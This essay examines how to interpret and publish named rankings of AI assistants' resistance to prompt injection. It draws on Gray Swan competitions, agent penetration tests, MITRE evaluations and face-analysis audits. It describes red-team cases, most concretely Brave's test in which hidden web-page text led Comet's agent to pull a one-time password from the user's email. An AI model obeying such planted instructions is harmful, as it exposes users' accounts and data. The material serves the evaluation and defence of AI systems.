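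Using one test procedure for every product is therefore not enough. Chouldechova and colleagues add the case of a benchmark whose questions have leaked into one system's training data. The procedure hasn't changed, but it no longer measures the same thing for that system. An identical procedure isn't always necessary either. A test of toxic language in Canada needs different materials in English and French, but the results can still be compared as long as both follow one definition of toxicity.

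The results of the invented study are easy to judge because the dummy password either arrives or doesn't. The study's weakness is that the team ran the same test 100 times, so the counts describe only how each assistant handles one planted text during one task. Another thousand runs would make the five rates more precise but wouldn't show how the assistants handle other attacks. To draw conclusions about prompt injection in general, the team would need to test a varied sample of attacks and tasks.

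### What 100 attempts can separate

Even for that one attack, another 100 attempts would give slightly different counts. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For the difference between A and C it is

√(0.12 × 0.88/100 + 0.18 × 0.82/100) ≈ 0.050,

or 5.0 percentage points. The observed difference of 6 points is about 1.2 standard errors, a ratio that statisticians call z. By convention, a difference counts as statistically significant if z is above 1.96, which would happen by chance about one time in twenty if the products were really equal. A and C don't come close. The 95% confidence interval runs from C being 4 points better than A to C being 16 points worse.

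To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 12% and 18%, the team would need about 550 attempts per product:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.18 × 0.82) / 0.06² ≈ 550.

A and B differ by only 3 points, so telling them apart would take about 2,000 attempts each. If 12% and 15% were the true rates, their order would reverse in nearly a quarter of reruns with 100 attempts each.

Comparing five products in pairs takes ten comparisons, and each extra one adds another chance of a false alarm. A simple correction divides the permitted 5% risk by ten, which raises the threshold for z from 1.96 to 2.81.

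| Pair | Difference in points | z | Above 2.81? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 0.6 | No |
| A and C | 6 | 1.2 | No |
| A and D | 9 | 1.7 | No |
| D and E | 19 | 3.0 | Yes |
| C and E | 22 | 3.5 | Yes |
| A and E | 28 | 4.8 | Yes |

B and E also differ clearly, with a z of 4.1. The difference between D and E is only slightly above the threshold, and a stricter test would put it close to the cutoff. No pair among A, B, C and D reaches even the uncorrected 1.96. The data therefore support one statement about order, that E did worse than the other four on this test. A ranking from 1 to 5 would add three steps that could easily be noise, and a report that hid E's result would omit the one large difference the team found.

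A count of zero also has a margin of error. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. After zero successes in n independent trials, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n, or 2.3% here.

Sampling error is almost irrelevant in very large tests. The 13-model public competition run by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) averaged about 21,000 attempts per model. At that size, the remaining questions are about coherence and validity, such as whether the participants attacked the models as real criminals would. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper with staff of the US and UK governments' AI testing institutes, so competing vendors can evidently take part in a common test.

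### A scorecard with 26 tests per model

Nguyen and Husain (2025), in *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, ran 13 attacks on five models. They built a mock university information system with each of two harness-building frameworks, AutoGen and CrewAI, and tried each attack once on every combination of model and framework, for a total of 130 tests, or 26 per model. In a "security scorecard", they ranked Amazon's Nova Pro first, with a refusal rate of 46.2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2 joint last, with 38.5%.

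That is 12 refusals against 10. The 7.7-point gap has a standard error of almost 14 points (z is about 0.6), and confirming a true difference of this size would take roughly 640 tests per model. Nguyen and Husain nevertheless write that Nova Pro had the strongest overall security and that performance "varied considerably" between the companies' models.

Small changes in scoring also change the order. Nguyen and Husain describe Attack 12 as a baseline request for legitimate student data, but they counted an answer to it as a successful attack. In response to two other attacks, Grok 2, running on CrewAI, invented a web page and a "secret" that decoded to "Hello world!". They acknowledge that such responses are hard to classify, but marked both as successes for the attacker. The table shows their published results recounted with each of these decisions changed in turn.

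| Model | Refusals as published (of 26) | Without attack 12 (of 24) | With Grok 2's two inventions counted as refusals (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 9 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 9 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Grok 2 | 10 | 10 | 12 |

Without attack 12, the two models in last place move up to second. If the inventions count as refusals, Grok 2 ties for first. Nova Pro's leading score is also questionable, because it sometimes got stuck in loops between agents, which counts as a rejection under the criteria.

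The difference between the two frameworks is much better supported. The models refused 34 of 65 attacks on AutoGen (52.3%) and 20 of 65 on CrewAI (30.8%), which gives a z of about 2.6. Each combination of attack and model ran on both frameworks, so the results also form 65 pairs. The outcome was the same in 51 pairs, and in the other 14 the attack worked on CrewAI but failed on AutoGen. If the frameworks were equally secure and the pairs independent, a 14 to 0 split in either direction would have a probability of about 1 in 8,000. Six of the 14 pairs involve Grok 2. Without them the split is 8 to 0, which would have a probability of 1 in 128 under the same assumptions.

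That result applies to the two systems that Nguyen and Husain built, on which they ran each of 13 attacks once. They attribute AutoGen's advantage to its design, in which an agent must explicitly decide to hand over a task and the next agent sees the whole conversation. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing only those features.

### Seven MCP clients and two orders

Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, gave each of seven MCP clients (applications that use MCP) a risk level based on its design and on published vulnerability reports. In November 2025, they also ran four attacks on each client and recorded the results in a grid of safe, partial and unsafe ratings, like the one in their other paper.

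| Client | Model in the tests | Risk level from documents | Safe / partial / unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Low to medium | 3 / 1 / 0 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Low to medium | 3 / 1 / 0 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Medium | 3 / 1 / 0 |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Medium to high | 3 / 1 / 0 |
| Cursor | Several, by default | Medium to high | 0 / 0 / 4 |
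| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a Grok model | High | 3 / 0 / 1 |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | Low to high | 1 / 3 / 0 |

Cline has the worst risk level, but after the experiments Huang and colleagues name it and Claude Desktop as the two most secure clients. They call the two rankings "slightly different". The two methods measure different things. The risk levels reflect how much an application can do without asking and how many serious flaws other people have already reported, and a popular, closely scrutinized product will collect more reports. The experiments record whether four particular attacks worked on one version.

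The ranking by Huang and colleagues doesn't follow directly from their experiments either. On the grid alone, four clients tie for first, and Cline, which ran a remote script when told to, isn't one of them. They placed Cline near the top because it recognised suspicious patterns and explained the danger to the user. That is a fair criterion, but it is different from stopping attacks. Claude Code and Gemini CLI each got one of their "safe" marks because a text terminal couldn't display the deceptive link the attack required.

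The clients also ran different models. The paper credits three of the refusals to read sensitive files to Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself, so Cursor might have done better on that attack with the same model. The finding that Cursor's default setup did badly is still fairly robust. The setup failed against all four attacks and had one of the higher risk levels. Yang and colleagues, who tested a later version with other attacks, also found Cursor the most susceptible of their three platforms.

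### Tiers instead of ranks

Buyers have to choose a product even when the evidence is imperfect, and an error that can reverse the order of two close competitors may be far too small to explain a large gap. Suppose the invented study had relied on a fallible judge. The judge could make a product with a true rate of 12% look like C, at 18%, by counting 7% of failed attacks as successes. To make it look like E, at 40%, the judge would have to miscount 32% of them, and do so for E but not for A. A team that checked a sample of transcripts by hand would probably notice an error that large.

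This is the case for tiers, groups of products that a study can tell apart, with no order inside a group. In the invented study, A, B, C and D would form one tier and E another. Four things would justify such a grouping:

- All products went through one test procedure, or the team has shown that the differences in procedure don't matter.
- The gaps between tiers exceed the sampling error after correction for the number of comparisons.
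- The grouping stays the same under other reasonable choices of judge, scoring rule and number of attempts.
- The boundaries fall at gaps in the results and not at a round number such as 20 successes.

The label also has to state what kind of use the tier covers. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts. In a graphical interface, with extended thinking and no safeguards, 78.6% succeeded by the 200th attempt. The kind of use can also change how models rank. At its release, Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, but it scored between two earlier Claude models on coding and computer-use safety tests.

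The results in *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suit tiers well, although they measure how well coding agents repair vulnerabilities rather than how well they resist attacks. Nine models attempted 353 tasks in each of two harnesses. All three leaders did better in the same harness, where GLM-5.3 solved 28.3% of the tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol 26.1% and DeepSeek-V4 Pro 24.9%. First and second place were eight tasks apart (z of about 0.7). The two weakest models solved less than 12% in both harnesses, far behind the leaders. When partial repairs earned credit, a fourth model, Kimi K3, came first in both harnesses. An expert also reviewed 100 repairs that had passed the automatic tests and judged 8 of them incomplete. If such errors were more common for one model than another, they could erase the two-point gap between first and second place, but not the thirteen-point gap between the leaders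 and the two weakest models.

Products in the same tier are not necessarily equal. With 100 attempts each, D's true rate could still be 19 points higher than A's. Results also don't always fall into clear groups. If the team added a sixth assistant, F, with 30 successes, it could tell F from A but not from D or E. Any line between the tiers would then separate two products that the team couldn't tell apart.

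## Why do some testers publish named rankings, and what do the disputes turn on?

The case for ranking starts from the fact that buyers can't easily find out how often an assistant would follow a planted instruction. They can compare the five invented assistants' prices and try their features, but using a product may not reveal a successful attack, because the attack can leave no trace in the answer the user reads.

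Suppose A's vendor spends $5 a month per customer on security and E's vendor spends nothing. If customers can't see the difference, A's vendor must either accept a smaller profit or raise its price and lose customers, so it has a reason to stop spending. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how the same mechanism can drive good used cars off the market, and in 2001 the security researcher Ross Anderson applied the argument to software. A published comparison can show customers the difference, which gives A's vendor a way to charge for the extra protection.

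A second reason to expect companies to spend too little on security is that part of the harm from weak security falls on outsiders, who have no contract with the company responsible (He, Lee and colleagues, 2015). *Cybersecurity Policies Design and Evaluation* proposes a government-sponsored institution that would monitor organisations' security and publish the results, much as Moody's and S&P rate bonds.

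Pooled results don't help the buyer much. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) studied code changes that five commercial coding agents and a comparison group of people had proposed to public software projects. An automatic search found suspicious security patterns in 2.9% of the agents' changes and 4.6% of the human ones, so the agents as a group looked safer. But the rate was 1.6% for Cursor and 9.5% for Claude Code. The named figures also need careful reading, because the median change from Claude Code was 495 lines long, against 61 to 96 for the other agents, and a longer change has more room for a suspicious pattern.

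### Does naming change what companies do?

In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how accurately three commercial products classified faces as male or female. Their study, Gender Shades, covered Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii. All three made the most mistakes on women with darker skin. The researchers sent the companies a version of the results without company names in December 2017 and published the names in February 2018.

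In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added products from Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had not covered. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest error rates for any group.

| Company | Named in Gender Shades | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
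| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |

In 2018, Amazon and Kairos performed much as the named companies had a year earlier. This suggests that naming companies led them to improve, but nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The researchers had also picked the original three partly for their market share, not at random. And IBM already had results from an updated product when the study became public, so it must have begun some of that work before publication, either after the private notice or earlier. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of public naming from that of private notice.

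He, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations’ Outbound Spam Volume?*, separated the two with a randomised experiment on 7,919 US organisations. They measured the spam leaving each organisation's network, because most spam comes from infected computers and is therefore a sign of weak security. They sorted the organisations into matched groups of three and treated each member differently:

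- The first heard nothing.
- The second received private emails with its spam volume, the addresses of its infected machines and its rank within its industry.
- The third received the same information and learned that anyone could look up its results on a public website.

The emails went out at the end of January and March 2014. Over the following six months, the public group as a whole did not send significantly less spam than the organisations that received no emails. Spam fell significantly only among the quarter of organisations that had sent the most beforehand. Based on the estimates in the 2015 working version, their spam fell by roughly 25%. Brooks, in *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity*, a University of Texas summary of the published study, puts the fall at a third. Private reports had no significant effect over the six months, although in the working version there was a smaller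 drop among the heaviest senders in the month after each email.

Few outsiders seem to have looked at the website. Of its 2,370 visitors, 79% came through the links in the emails, so most probably worked for the organisations concerned. If so, the heavy senders reacted more to the prospect of being seen than to losing customers.

An earlier project that publicly ranked the worst spam senders found a broader effect. In *Reputation as Public Policy for Internet Security*, Tang, Linden and colleagues compared eight countries and estimated that publication reduced outgoing spam by about 16%. But *Improving Internet Security Through Social Information and Social Comparison*, which covers the same project, reports that organisations were less likely to cut their own spam when the top spammer sent more. In the invented study, the vendors of B, C and D might likewise feel less pressure to improve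 when they see E's 40.

Gender Shades tested naming, and the spam studies tested naming together with ranking. The randomised experiment had no group that was public but unranked, so it can't show what the ranks added. None of these studies tested today's AI agents, and the problems they covered were easier to fix. An organisation can clean an infected computer, and a face-analysis company can train on more varied photographs, but no vendor has a complete fix for prompt injection. Publicity may achieve less when vendors don't know how to fix the problem.

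### The Gray Swan competitions

The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people attack AI models for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one it held with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants tried to make 22 models break the rules of 44 simulated jobs, such as a shopping assistant that must not sell weapons to a child. Of about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 succeeded. The sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

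Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, but the published chart names the models. Automated judges scored the attempts, and government experts could hear appeals. According to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, the models' attack success rates ranged from 1.5% to 6.7%, and Anthropic's Claude models did best.

Those rates are low partly because they count every failed attempt. The organisers also selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. With one try per scenario, the models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten tries, most models broke them in nearly all scenarios. First place therefore didn't mean that a model was safe to leave unattended. The organisers warn that OpenAI's o3 joined late, which may have inflated its rate.

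The organisers took more care to make the comparison fair in the competition's late-2025 successor, the 13-model contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*. Each participant saw the models under random false names, so nobody could concentrate on a famous one, and most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers. The organisers found no clear link between the number of attackers and the success rate.

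The top of that ranking was more stable than the bottom. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came last in the live contest. The organisers then collected 2,679 successful attacks and ran all the suitable ones against every model. In this rerun, attacks succeeded more often against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%) than against Gemini 2.5 Pro (45%). Claude Opus 4.5 came first again, with 2.5%. The rerun had its own bias, since it included attacks that had already beaten the model being tested, and the weaker models had supplied more of them.

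The organisers caution against reading the rates as measures of security in real use. Unlike most real attackers, participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for. The ranking covers models under those conditions and leaves out most of what a vendor's harness might add.

Later rounds may fill that gap. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists repeat competitions up to August 2026. It also describes a three-week public contest, co-sponsored by Reflection and other AI companies, against the harnesses that vendors ship.

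### The AI Risk Quadrant

A tester can also rank products without running the same attacks on all of them. In June 2026 Adversa, a company that sells AI security testing, published scores for 100 named agents. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) assesses each agent on three dimensions.

| Dimension | What it estimates | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Attack surface | How easily someone could take control of the agent | Ten weighted routes of attack, adjusted for published vulnerabilities |
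| Blast radius | How much damage a hijacked agent could do | Six factors |
| Defence controls | How far the agent's defences reduce the risk | Five components |

The quadrant plots each agent's attack surface against its defence controls. Only 11% of the agents have a large attack surface and strong defences, while 40% have a large attack surface and weak defences. About two thirds of the agents with a small attack surface have strong defences.

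Each agent also gets a single overall score, which rises when strong defences accompany broad capabilities and falls when they don't. Even a well-defended agent loses points for limited capability, so a buyer who wants a narrow tool precisely because it can do little harm should not rely on the overall score.

Neelou and colleagues divide the agents into ten classes, such as coding agents, browser agents and voice agents. An attacker who takes over a coding agent may be able to run commands on a computer, while one who manipulates a voice agent may only get it to mislead a caller. A difference between their scores would mostly reflect their different jobs. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* relays the advice to compare agents only within the same class and quadrant. The publication doesn't entirely follow this advice, since it recommends the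 overall score for comparing all agents and ranks the ten classes against each other.

The inputs are a bigger problem than the classes. By the scorers' own count, 83% of the credit they gave for defences has no public evidence behind it. Neelou told Help Net Security that vendors claim certain controls, or are expected to have them, while the technical evidence remains weak. That supports the argument that buyers can't see security for themselves, but it also means the defence scores depend heavily on claims no outsider has checked.

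Published vulnerabilities also count toward the attack-surface score, so closely examined products are penalized. Neelou and colleagues warn buyers to read a clean record as "unexamined, not safe". They also advise scoring every agent twice, once as the vendor ships it and once as the customer configures it, because the two scores for one platform can differ by more than the average scores of whole classes do.

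### Who chooses the weights?

Suppose a tester scores two agents out of 100 on each of two things: resisting attacks, and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. Agent X gets 80 and 40, and agent Y gets 55 and 60. Which agent ranks higher depends on how much weight the tester gives each score.

| Weight on resisting attacks | Weight on limiting damage | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 60 | 57.5 |
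| 30% | 70% | 52 | 58.5 |

A hospital with sensitive records might reasonably prefer Y, while a student with a hobby project might prefer X. A tester who publishes only an overall ranking decides for both of them which product is better. MITRE, a non-profit that tests security products, names the products but refuses to rank them.

People who publish rankings can reply that every buyer has to weigh these things, and that most will do it less carefully than a specialist. If the tester publishes the weights and the separate marks, a buyer who disagrees can recalculate the result. Neelou and colleagues publish their weights, but few buyers are likely to recalculate 100 scores. A tester can also check which parts of the order stay the same under other sensible weights, and report only those.

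The problem also affects conclusions that sound like measurements. Neelou and colleagues report that whether an agent can run tools explains 76% of the variation in blast radius. But blast radius is a score they built from six factors they chose, so the 76% reflects both the agents and the scoring system.

### Old results and practised vendors

AI companies replace their models every few months, so a ranking may describe products they no longer promote. Gray Swan's paper on the spring 2025 competition appeared in July, after Anthropic had moved from Claude 3.7 to Claude 4, as The Decoder pointed out. The late 2025 competition had the same problem with its last-place model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the organisers added the newer Gemini 3 Pro to their rerun, 16% of the attacks succeeded against it, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A competitor could still have quoted Google's last place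 after Google had released a much more resistant model.

Testers can update a ranking by testing again. Gray Swan has repeated its competition several times, and the AI Risk Quadrant is meant to be quarterly. Repeated tests also let vendors see how their changes affect their position, which a single ranking can't do.

However, a vendor that knows the test can prepare for it. Gray Swan gives the AI companies involved the successful attacks on their own models so they can strengthen those models. A company could train its next model on those attacks and do well in a rerun without getting better at resisting new ones. The organisers therefore write new scenarios for each round, and they planned to keep the leaderboard for the 2025 attacks private.

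Keeping the test secret only partly solves the problem. The Gender Shades researchers did not give their photographs to the companies, but their paper contained enough information for others to rebuild the collection. IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for women with darker skin, compared with 16.97% in the August 2018 test. IBM had counted only the answers in which its program was more than 99% confident, so the two figures came from different test procedures.

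Companies may also fix only what the test measures. Raji and Buolamwini found large improvements in telling men from women. In 2019 the US standards institute NIST tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on other tasks, including checking whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. Progress on one task is therefore weak evidence of progress on another. Because NIST tested most of the industry, though, its results don't show that the three named companies neglected other tasks.

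If a test uses realistic attacks, a vendor that prepares by learning to block them also protects its customers against those attacks. Preparation does harm when buyers take the improved score as evidence about attacks the test left out.

### Does a ranking help attackers?

In the invented study, a named ranking would lead criminals to attack E first, and E's customers might need months to switch to another product. Criminals could identify E as the weakest themselves, but the ranking would spare them the work of buying all five assistants and running a few dozen attempts on each.

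The closest evidence is about publishing software flaws, not rankings. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* reports that after full public disclosure of a flaw, attacks began earlier and reached more of the potential targets, but the total volume of attacks did not change. A ranking without technical details gives an attacker much less information than a full description of a flaw, so its effect is probably smaller. It could still influence which product an attacker targets.

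The results of Gray Swan's late 2025 competition suggest that the text of the attacks is more dangerous than the ranking of the models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, the least resistant, worked on Opus 4.5. Someone looking for a reusable attack would therefore learn more from the few attacks that beat Opus 4.5 than from the many that beat Qwen3 VL. The organisers published the ranking but released only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen and on none of the closed models. Other researchers can ask the organisers to run the full set.

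A tester can reduce the remaining risk through coordinated disclosure. This works best when E has a specific mistake in its harness that the vendor can correct. If E's model is easier to fool, there may be no quick fix, and the tester has to decide whether future buyers' need to know outweighs the risk to current customers.

### When the tester sells a rival product

The security company Snyk sells Snyk Code, a program that searches source code for vulnerabilities using fixed rules instead of a language model. In October 2026, Tal, Liu and colleagues, who all work for Snyk, compared it with competitors' AI tools in *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*. Their benchmark, VulnBench 2.0, contains 108 vulnerabilities in 20 web applications. It measures how well a tool finds flaws in other people's code, not how well the tool itself resists attack.

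Snyk Code came first with 89 vulnerabilities. Claude Code's security review, running Anthropic's Opus 5 at a high effort setting, came second with 85. Tal and colleagues state that a gap this small could easily be chance. Their additional results show how much the comparison depends on the scoring and the setup.

| What the researchers counted | Snyk Code | Claude Code with Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
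| Vulnerabilities found under the main rule (of 108) | 89 | 85 |
| The same, if one report can cover two vulnerabilities (of 108) | 89 | 89 |
| Vulnerabilities found when Claude Code used a general prompt instead of its built-in review policy (of 105) | 87 | 93 |
| Share of all reports that matched a listed vulnerability | 20.9% | 74.6% |
| The same share, counting only the types of flaw in the benchmark | 69% | 81% |

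Snyk's product leads in the first row, which is the headline result. Tal and colleagues defend that emphasis with the reasonable argument that users mainly want to know whether a scanner finds the flaws that exist. But a team with little time to read reports might care more about the last two rows. The third row comes from a single extra run on 19 of the applications, about a month later. It suggests that Claude Code's lower count is largely due to instructions to leave out certain kinds of flaw.

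OpenAI could object to a different rule, which normally gave a tool credit only if it located both the point where an attacker's input enters the program and the point where it does damage, each to within two lines. OpenAI's Codex Security with GPT-5.6 Sol found 34 vulnerabilities under this rule. It had identified the right files for 80, but often pointed to a line slightly above the dangerous one. Snyk's researchers argue that a developer needs the exact line, but some developers may find a report useful even if the dangerous line is six lines further down.

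The researchers disclosed several possible sources of bias. The head of the Snyk Code product is a co-author, five of the applications had appeared in Snyk demonstrations, and some of the instructions for planting vulnerabilities included examples from a Snyk database. The test may also have favoured the AI tools, because models from OpenAI and Anthropic had helped to write the planted flaws. The researchers also rescored the results under 20 alternative rules. Snyk Code and Claude Code with Opus 5 took the first two places every time, with Snyk Code first under 18 of the rules. The data are public, so Anthropic and OpenAI can rescore the results under their own rules.

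Brave, which makes a web browser, tested a rival browser, Perplexity's Comet, without publishing a ranking. Comet includes an AI agent that can act on the user's behalf. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) describes how Brave's researchers put instructions in a web page where a person wouldn't see them. When the user asked Comet to summarise the page, the agent followed the instructions and could, for example, fetch a one-time password from the user's email.

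Brave reported the flaw privately in July 2025 and published it in August. Perplexity replied that it had worked with Brave to fix the problem, but Brave said further testing showed the fix was incomplete. In October Brave described similar flaws in Comet and another AI browser and called them a problem for the whole category.

Brave had a commercial reason to look for flaws in Comet, but its motive doesn't affect whether the attack worked. Perplexity, or anyone else with the browser, could run the same test. A ranking by a rival is harder to check, because the rival has chosen the tasks, the settings and the scoring. The choice of target can still mislead. If Brave had examined only Comet, readers might have concluded that other AI browsers were safer. Vardanyan, who retells the episode, also has an interest, having founded a company with its own browser agent. Vardanyan argues that general-purpose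 agents like Comet are unsafe and that specialised ones are better.

Independent testers can depend on the companies they test in less obvious ways. AI companies sponsored both of Gray Swan's competitions, and staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper on the later one. Anthropic's models did best, while Google's model came last and Google had no co-author on the paper. However, co-authorship did not guarantee a good result, since Meta's SecAlign belonged to a group of openly available models that generally did poorly. Hiding the models' names from participants also made it harder for anyone to favour a sponsor.

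### What fair-rating codes require

Antivirus vendors and testers argued about rankings long before AI agents existed. Vendors complained that testers used unrealistic samples or wrong settings, while testers said vendors objected only when they lost. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include both, adopted a standard for running tests in 2018. In 2017, the US Chamber of Commerce published principles for companies that rate other organisations' security from the outside, as a credit agency rates borrowers.

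| Safeguard | AMTSO's testing standard | Chamber of Commerce principles |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The tester announces the test and publishes a plan before it begins | The rating company explains its methods and warns customers before changing them |
| Comment | Vendors that take part can comment on the plan and the results | Rated organisations can supply corrections or clarifications |
| Disputes | The plan sets out how vendors can challenge results | Any rated organisation can challenge its rating, whether or not it is a customer |
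| Money | The tester discloses how it funded the test and any material conflicts of interest | Commercial agreements must not directly affect a rating |

A right of comment would have let OpenAI argue against the two-line rule before Snyk published its table. Snyk Code's own team did see part of the study early. It learned of seven real vulnerabilities that its product had missed and shipped an update for one of them before publication, although the researchers kept the original scores. A fair procedure would give every vendor the same opportunity. For the AI Risk Quadrant, a dispute process would let a vendor supply evidence for a defence that the scorers couldn't verify.

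Advance notice lets a vendor prepare a special version of its product for the test or tighten settings that ordinary customers leave alone. A tester can limit this by announcing the method but not the exact attacks, and by buying the product through normal channels. Comment periods also delay publication, and a new model may replace the tested one within weeks.

Some testers have also feared that vendors would use such rules to control them. NSS Labs, a testing company, sued AMTSO and several vendors in 2018. A right to comment is easier to defend than a right to approve, because the vendor can correct a wrong version number or publish its objection beside the result while the tester still decides what to print.

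Disclosing who paid for a ranking doesn't by itself make the ranking accurate. Snyk's readers know who paid for VulnBench, but they can judge whether the two-line rule is fair only because Snyk also published the individual results and the effect of other rules. Readers would have to take more on trust from a tester who had no commercial interest but kept those details private.

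## What happens when a tester names products but refuses to rank them?

MITRE, a non-profit that tests security products without ranking them, has published named results since 2018. Its ATT&CK Evaluations, named after MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods, cover endpoint detection and response products, which watch a company's computers for intruders and alert the security staff. The evaluations are the longest record of what vendors, analysts and buyers do with detailed but unranked results, although the products tested aren't AI agents.

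### How a round works

MITRE picks one or more real attacker groups and names them months in advance. Forrester, a research firm that advises technology buyers, pointed out after an early round that vendors volunteer and pay to take part. For the 2025 round, MITRE (2025) chose Scattered Spider, a criminal group that tricks employees and abuses cloud accounts, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group. MITRE's staff rebuild each group's known methods as a series of steps and carry them out on a test network that the vendor's product protects.

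Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* describes the order of MITRE's 2024 tests. MITRE first tested whether the product detected the attack. The vendor then had a day to change the product's settings and try again. MITRE ran the protection tests last, to measure whether the product could block an attack.

MITRE reports whether the product detected each step and how useful the information was. The lowest grade is "none", and the highest grades go to alerts that explain what the attacker was trying to do and how. The results also show which detections came only after a change of settings, and include screenshots and, since 2024, counts of alerts and false alarms. An online page lets readers compare vendors side by side. But IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR*, a 2026 article in the German trade press, emphasises that MITRE publishes only raw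 counts. Someone else, usually the vendor, calculates every percentage and ranking that a buyer sees.

### Why MITRE doesn't rank

MITRE Engenuity's *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations* says that the evaluations "are not a competitive analysis" and that MITRE works with each vendor separately. Vendors can adjust settings halfway through because the evaluations are partly meant to help them improve their products. Trifiletti, in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, adds that buyers have different environments and need to find the product that fits theirs.

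Another difficulty is that ranking the 2025 entries would have meant comparing a tool that the buyer must operate with a service that includes operators. In earlier years most vendors had submitted one kind of tool, but Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* notes that in 2025 Trend Micro combined modules for computers, networks and cloud services, while Cyberani entered several tools as part of a service it runs for its customers.

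Wen Masters, a MITRE vice president whom Trifiletti quotes, likens the evaluations to the certificates that builders earn for meeting safety standards. The comparison is weak because a certificate has a pass mark and MITRE sets none, so a product can miss most of the steps and still count as having taken part.

### Everybody wins

Minutes after the round that imitated the criminal groups Carbanak and FIN7, a vendor emailed Forrester to say it had "dominated" the evaluation. TechSpective (2022) called Cybereason's results in that year's round the best in the evaluations' history and directed readers to Cybereason's own webinar about them. In the same round, SentinelOne was the only vendor to report 108 detections out of 109, according to Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025).

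A year later, only Palo Alto Networks claimed a "perfect score", but CrowdStrike and Microsoft also announced 100% coverage. Techzine traces the disagreement to steps that a product logged without raising an alert. CrowdStrike and Microsoft counted those steps as detections. A stricter rule excludes them, because security staff would have had to find the log entries themselves.

Vendors can also reach 100% by changing the product. Some of the steps MITRE carries out, such as opening a command shell, are things ordinary users do every day. A product that raises an alert every time will miss nothing, but it will also be unusable. In remarks that MITRE reproduced from the news site CyberScoop, William Booth, who managed the evaluations, said that certain vendors in the 2024 results had detected 100% of the attack steps with a false-positive rate of 90%. Booth didn't name them, but anyone could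 look them up in MITRE's tables.

The 2025 round produced four very different summaries of the same results.

| Who calculated it | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, about its own product | Detection and protection | 100% for both, no false positives |
| Techzine | Average detection rate of the participants | Almost 100% |
| IT-Administrator | Alerts of the two highest grades, without a change of settings | Median of 33 steps out of 90 (37%) |
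| VectorCertain, which sells a rival product | Attack steps blocked, before any change of settings | 31% for the best products |

CrowdStrike's detection claim, which TechSpective (2025) reported, may hold under the strict count. IT-Administrator found that three products, which it doesn't name, caught 89 or 90 of the 90 steps without a false alarm, while the weakest caught ten. The high average hid this gap, and buyers who saw only the vendors' advertisements would not have known about it.

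The two figures for protection are harder to reconcile. In a press release, VectorCertain named CrowdStrike and Cybereason as joint leaders with 31%. Part of the difference probably comes from what each company counted. If a product stops an attack at the fourth of ten steps, its vendor can say the attack was stopped, and a competitor can say three steps got through.

VectorCertain also presented missing results as a failure by the whole industry. It reported that every vendor had scored zero in a test of attacks on identity providers, the services that handle logins. Forrester explains that the results page shows no responses for this test because MITRE dropped it, as the attack was too difficult to tell from legitimate administrative work.

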